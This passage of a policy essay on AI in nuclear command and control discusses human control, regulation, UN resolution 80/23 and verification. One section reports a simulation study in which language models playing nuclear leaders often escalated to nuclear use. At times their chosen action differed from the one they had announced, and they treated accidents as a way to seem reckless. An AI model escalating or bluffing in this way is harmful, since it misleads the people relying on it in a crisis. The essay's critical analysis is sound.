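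This objection is persuasive for use-or-lose pressure, which depends on one government fearing another. British and French submarines could do terrible damage to the United States, but American presidents do not fear an attack from them. The objection is weaker for false alarms. Training data caused the 1979 alert, which required no change in Soviet policy. In the detector example, politics largely determines how likely an attack seems beforehand, but how often the alarm is wrong depends largely on the technology. Better relations would make a false alarm easier to dismiss but would not prevent one.

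### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The simulated crises that the Irregular Warfare Center describes appear to come from *AI Arms and Influence*, a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (Payne, 2026). Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

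On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

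At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes. When they did, they became less aggressive but made no concessions.

A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step that the accident rule raised to all-out war. Some models' reasoning also treated their own accidents as an advantage, because the opponent might now think them more reckless than they were. Real leaders might instead have tried to explain the mistake.

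GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadline was the turn on which a losing side's defeat became final. It did not give the model less time to check a warning, so the result does not show that time pressure causes escalation. Payne also notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story.

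The rules probably account for some of the escalation. A side generally gained territory by taking a more escalatory action than its opponent, and enough territory won the game. One of the two leaders' profiles also described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. No people played the same game, so it is unknown whether they would have been more careful. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions on every point and that newer models may behave differently. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

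We can learn even less from the study about real command systems. It had no sensors, warning officers or launch crews, and Payne chose the accident rate. It also did not test the danger the surveyed experts described, of a person accepting bad advice from a machine. Testing that would require human players who receive AI advice, some of it wrong, and have only a few minutes to decide whether to believe it.

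## Human control over nuclear use and the case for regulation

Kühn does not seem to have taken a public position of his own on human control of nuclear decisions. His closest remark concerns other weapons and is reported second-hand in *Dokumentation des SWR*, a summary of a television film from March 2021 on the German website Neue Entspannungspolitik. According to the summary, he criticised new precision weapons and the way their supporters promote them. He thought this promotion encouraged people to imagine a "clean war" of AI against AI without human victims, which he called a utopia.

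Kühn has written more about regulation. When governments discuss rules for AI and nuclear weapons, they discuss human control most. Su and Chernavskikh (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, found no international framework designed for the problem. They wanted governments to go beyond the phrase "human in the loop", work out how much control is necessary, and decide which uses of AI to rule out.

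### What human control would require

The phrase can stand for at least three demands:

- A human gives the launch order.
- A human can check the warning and the advice behind it.
- A human has time to refuse.

Suppose a president hears that missiles will land in nine minutes. An AI assessment on a screen gives a 97 per cent chance that the attack is real and recommends a strike on the attacker's remaining missiles. (The figures are invented.)

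A rule that only a human may give the order would not help this president, who already makes the decision. The rule is meant to exclude a "dead hand", a system that launches by itself when it detects an attack. Some American military researchers have called for one, according to Neue Entspannungspolitik. The usual argument is that faster missiles may leave leaders no time to respond, so only an automatic reply would deter an attack. The AI researcher Karl Hans Bläsius objected that people consider the possibility of a false alarm and know what a launch would mean, and that they have so far always decided against a nuclear strike. This record is encouraging, but it rests on few cases because serious alarms have been rare. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks that researchers and policymakers have fixated on the fear of AI launching weapons and neglected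 more realistic threats.

Being able to check the assessment would help the president much more. The figure of 97 per cent means little to someone who does not know where it came from. Officers would need to see the unprocessed satellite and radar data separately, so that they could compare them as officers did in 1979. If the program has merged the data and nobody can separate them, a second opinion will just repeat the program's answer. The recommended strike needs checking as well, since the software may have left out better options, including waiting. FIfF (2021), a German association of computer professionals, pointed out that other events may coincide with a false alarm and appear to be connected with it, so someone has to ask whether they really are.

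The demand for time is harder to pin down. Under the American procedure, a president who does nothing has refused to launch, so in one sense refusing takes no time. If a machine were instead set to fire unless someone stopped it, a president who was still thinking when the time ran out would have agreed by default. Even under the American procedure, a president needs time to find good enough reasons to refuse when advisers are warning that the land-based missiles will be lost. If comparing the sensors takes five of the nine minutes, four are left to discuss the result. Better software might save a minute or two, but a president whose submarines can retaliate the next day gains far more time. This demand therefore depends at least as much on a country's weapons and war plans as on its software.

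A group of Nobel laureates called for human control, more time to judge whether information is reliable, and a "two-person rule" requiring at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their declaration appears in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. An American president currently needs nobody's consent to use nuclear weapons. A second person might notice a mistake, but would be less likely to if both people were looking at the same AI assessment. A second person with a veto could also block retaliation for a real attack, which supporters of nuclear deterrence would see as a weakness.

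### Kühn's case for regulation

In *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?*, Kühn (2019) argued that we can. The essay first appeared at the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum, and the Carnegie Endowment published it on 9 May 2019. He wrote that states have regulated military technology to limit suffering, to keep certain technologies from certain actors, and to prevent nuclear war. As an early example of the first purpose, he mentions a papal ban on crossbows from 1139.

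Much of the essay is about three assumptions that Kühn considered misleading.

One objection to regulation is that technology now moves too fast for it. Kühn doubted that today's technologies emerge much faster than earlier ones. He conceded that rules probably cannot keep pace, but argued that they never have. States took almost a quarter of a century to agree global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and almost 50 years from the first long-range rocket launches to set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement to restrict missile exports. This is a good answer to the claim that late regulation is useless, but it is less reassuring about the years before the rules arrive, which in the nuclear case included the Cuban Missile Crisis.

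Kühn also rejected the idea that new technology breaks old treaties. In the past, he argued, governments that wanted to keep an agreement sent disputes about new weapons to technical working groups and adjusted the rules. If they no longer do so, it is because they have lost interest in restraint. America's retreat from multilateral diplomacy worried him more than any invention. The expiry in February 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, seems to fit this view. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the quarrel that followed as being about who refused to negotiate with whom, and hardly mentions new technology.

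The last assumption is that Cold War ideas about escalation still work. A government can warn a rival by moving bombers where the rival will see them, but displaying a secret cyber weapon as a warning risks inadvertent escalation. Kühn also asked what would count as an escalatory act on a battlefield populated mainly by robots, where at first nobody gets hurt. He did not want to discard the old concepts while states still rely on nuclear deterrence, and he offered no replacement.

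#### Controlling effects instead of inventions

Three years later, in *Negative Multiplicity*, Favaro and two colleagues made a more specific proposal. They argued in their conclusions that regulating new technologies one after another, in order of urgency or ease, may be difficult, and that controls may have to cover several technologies at once and aim at the effects that states want to avoid. The experts they surveyed did not vote on this proposal.

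Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. A country with good defences might hope to strike first and shoot down any surviving missiles the enemy fired back. The enemy would then want more missiles, and in a crisis might fear being disarmed. The negotiators therefore linked limits on defensive missiles to limits on offensive ones.

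For AI, a rule of this kind might forbid interference with another state's nuclear command systems by any means, including AI cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons and hypersonic missiles. (The example is not from the report.) Such a rule would also cover new ways of doing the same damage. But the satellites and networks used for nuclear command often serve conventional forces too, and a military fighting a conventional war would want to attack them. The negotiators of the 1972 treaty had an easier task because they could limit interceptors and radars, which are large and countable. So while the treaty is a good precedent for linking two kinds of weapon, it is a weaker one for controlling many technologies by their effects.

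The authors also warned that time for preventive arms control could soon run out, although they advised some scepticism about the forecast dates. It may already have been late for two of the four uses of AI, namely information warfare and cyber operations. The experts rated both among the most deployable of the high-impact technologies in 2021.

In 2025 Kühn and Heather Williams, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, published a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on governing new technologies, based on two workshops held in Washington and Hamburg in 2023. The contributors used historical cases, comparisons and new data sets to study unilateral deterrence policies as well as treaties. According to IFSH's *Governing the Impact of Emerging Technologies*, they concluded that successful governance depends on a combination of the actors involved, the timing of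 regulation and the nature of the technology.

Some of these factors favour regulating AI in nuclear command, and others make it harder. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so few parties are needed, but private companies develop much of the software. The timing may still be favourable for the launch decision itself, if no government has yet given it to a machine. The nature of the technology is the main difficulty, since software is easy to copy, change and hide. In *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, published in the same journal, Nelson (2025) suggested that arms control should concentrate on the qualities of weapons and not their quantities. That approach would suit software better than a numerical limit.

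### Does rivalry rule out agreement?

Favaro and colleagues expected the United States, Russia and China to resist new controls. The experts had forecast that the three countries' technologies would develop along similar lines until 2040, and the team thought that even a mistaken belief in approaching parity could intensify competition. Each government might prefer to compete freely for some years before considering limits. The team's current example was the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which had stalled partly because great powers still hoped for an advantage.

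But the authors also made the opposite case. A state with a monopoly on a technology has little reason to give it up. Once its rivals have it too, they may use it against that state, and talks look more attractive. For hypersonic weapons, the authors suggested talks between two or all three of the powers.

Both arguments may be right at different times. While one side is catching up, the leader hopes to stay ahead and the follower does not want a treaty that locks in its inferiority. Agreement becomes more likely when neither expects to win the race. The dispute over nuclear arsenals at the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) seems to belong to the earlier stage. The United States proposed multilateral talks. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the Chinese delegate dismissed the proposal as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto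 others. Parity in AI would also be much harder to recognise than parity in missiles. Two governments with equally good software could each believe the other was ahead.

### Where governments stand

Despite their rivalry, the United States and China reached one small agreement on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain use longer wording that covers human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Both texts appear in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23.

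The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes this as the first such official policy among the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports the commitment.

In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies. The table compares these texts and the Nobel laureates' declaration with the three demands.

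| Text | A human gives the order | A human can check the warning and advice | A human has time to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US posture review, 2022 | Yes | Partly | Not mentioned |
| French and British policy | Yes | Partly | Not mentioned |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Partly | A concern, with no specific requirement |
| Nobel laureates' declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |

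"Partly" means that the text covers the information behind a decision, or the whole command system, but does not state what the human must be able to do. An officer who passed the 97 per cent assessment to the president without looking at the radar data would still be a human in the loop.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution, which is not legally binding, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, write that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained, which means that China abstained.

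These votes do not show that the opponents want machines to launch nuclear weapons, since Britain and France voted against a principle close to their own stated policy. They may have disliked the resolution's repeated references to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, or the prospect of other states supervising their command systems. A broader resolution on military AI passed the same day by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed that one too, but Britain, France and China did not. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, calls resolution 80/23 a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

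The NPT review conference in New York, in April and May 2026, achieved less. The first draft of its final document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to the dangers of mixing conventional and nuclear forces. By the fourth revision both references had gone, leaving only a milder passage on discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). InDepthNews (2026) reported that Russia alone had opposed the wording on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts. But all five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific promises on reducing the number and role of their weapons, according to Flatoff and Kimball.

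The conference would have produced no agreed text on human control even if it had succeeded. It failed mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. The next conference is in 2031.

States without nuclear weapons have continued to call for human control over them. The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons did so in early December 2026, at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The talks on autonomous weapons, which Kühn called a positive signal in 2019, have moved slowly. They ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russian opposition weakened the outcome.

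### Can anyone verify limits on software?

Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot tell from outside a command centre whether a program there can launch weapons or only give advice. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists the difficulty of verifying international agreements as one of five principles for AI in this field. In a lecture summarised in the Humanistische Union's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Rüstungskontrolle*, the German researcher Nico Lück explained why the usual methods do not transfer well to AI. Inspectors normally rely on a weapon's appearance, inner workings or visible capabilities, or on the look of the vehicle that carries it, but two identical drones may run completely different software.

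Access to the code would solve only part of the problem, because operators could install another version after the inspectors left. Nuclear-armed states are also unlikely to show a rival how their command systems work, since that could reveal how to attack those systems.

One reply is that some pledges are useful without verification. A government has its own reasons not to let a faulty program start a nuclear war, so it gains little by cheating. An automatic retaliation system, or "dead hand", also deters only adversaries who know about it, so there is little reason to build one in secret. This argument is plausible, but the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter and kept it secret, perhaps because it reassured Soviet leaders that they could wait before launching. The Soviet Union also ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons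 Convention, which has no inspection system.

Openness could help a little. The voluntary reports in resolution 80/23 would let other governments ask questions and notice when an answer changed. Technical working groups like those Kühn described could discuss how each side tests its warning software, without exchanging code. The General Assembly also mentioned that AI might improve disarmament verification. That could make it easier to count weapons or find hidden sites, but it would not show what a program in a rival's command centre is allowed to do.

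A more promising reply is to set limits that inspectors can verify. If two countries stored some of their warheads apart from the missiles, they could not launch those missiles with nuclear warheads within minutes, whatever the software recommended. Inspectors could check the storage sites. This would give people time to refuse, which the official texts above mostly neglect, and it fits the idea of controlling effects instead of inventions. A serious drawback is that each side might fear the other would put its warheads back first in a crisis.
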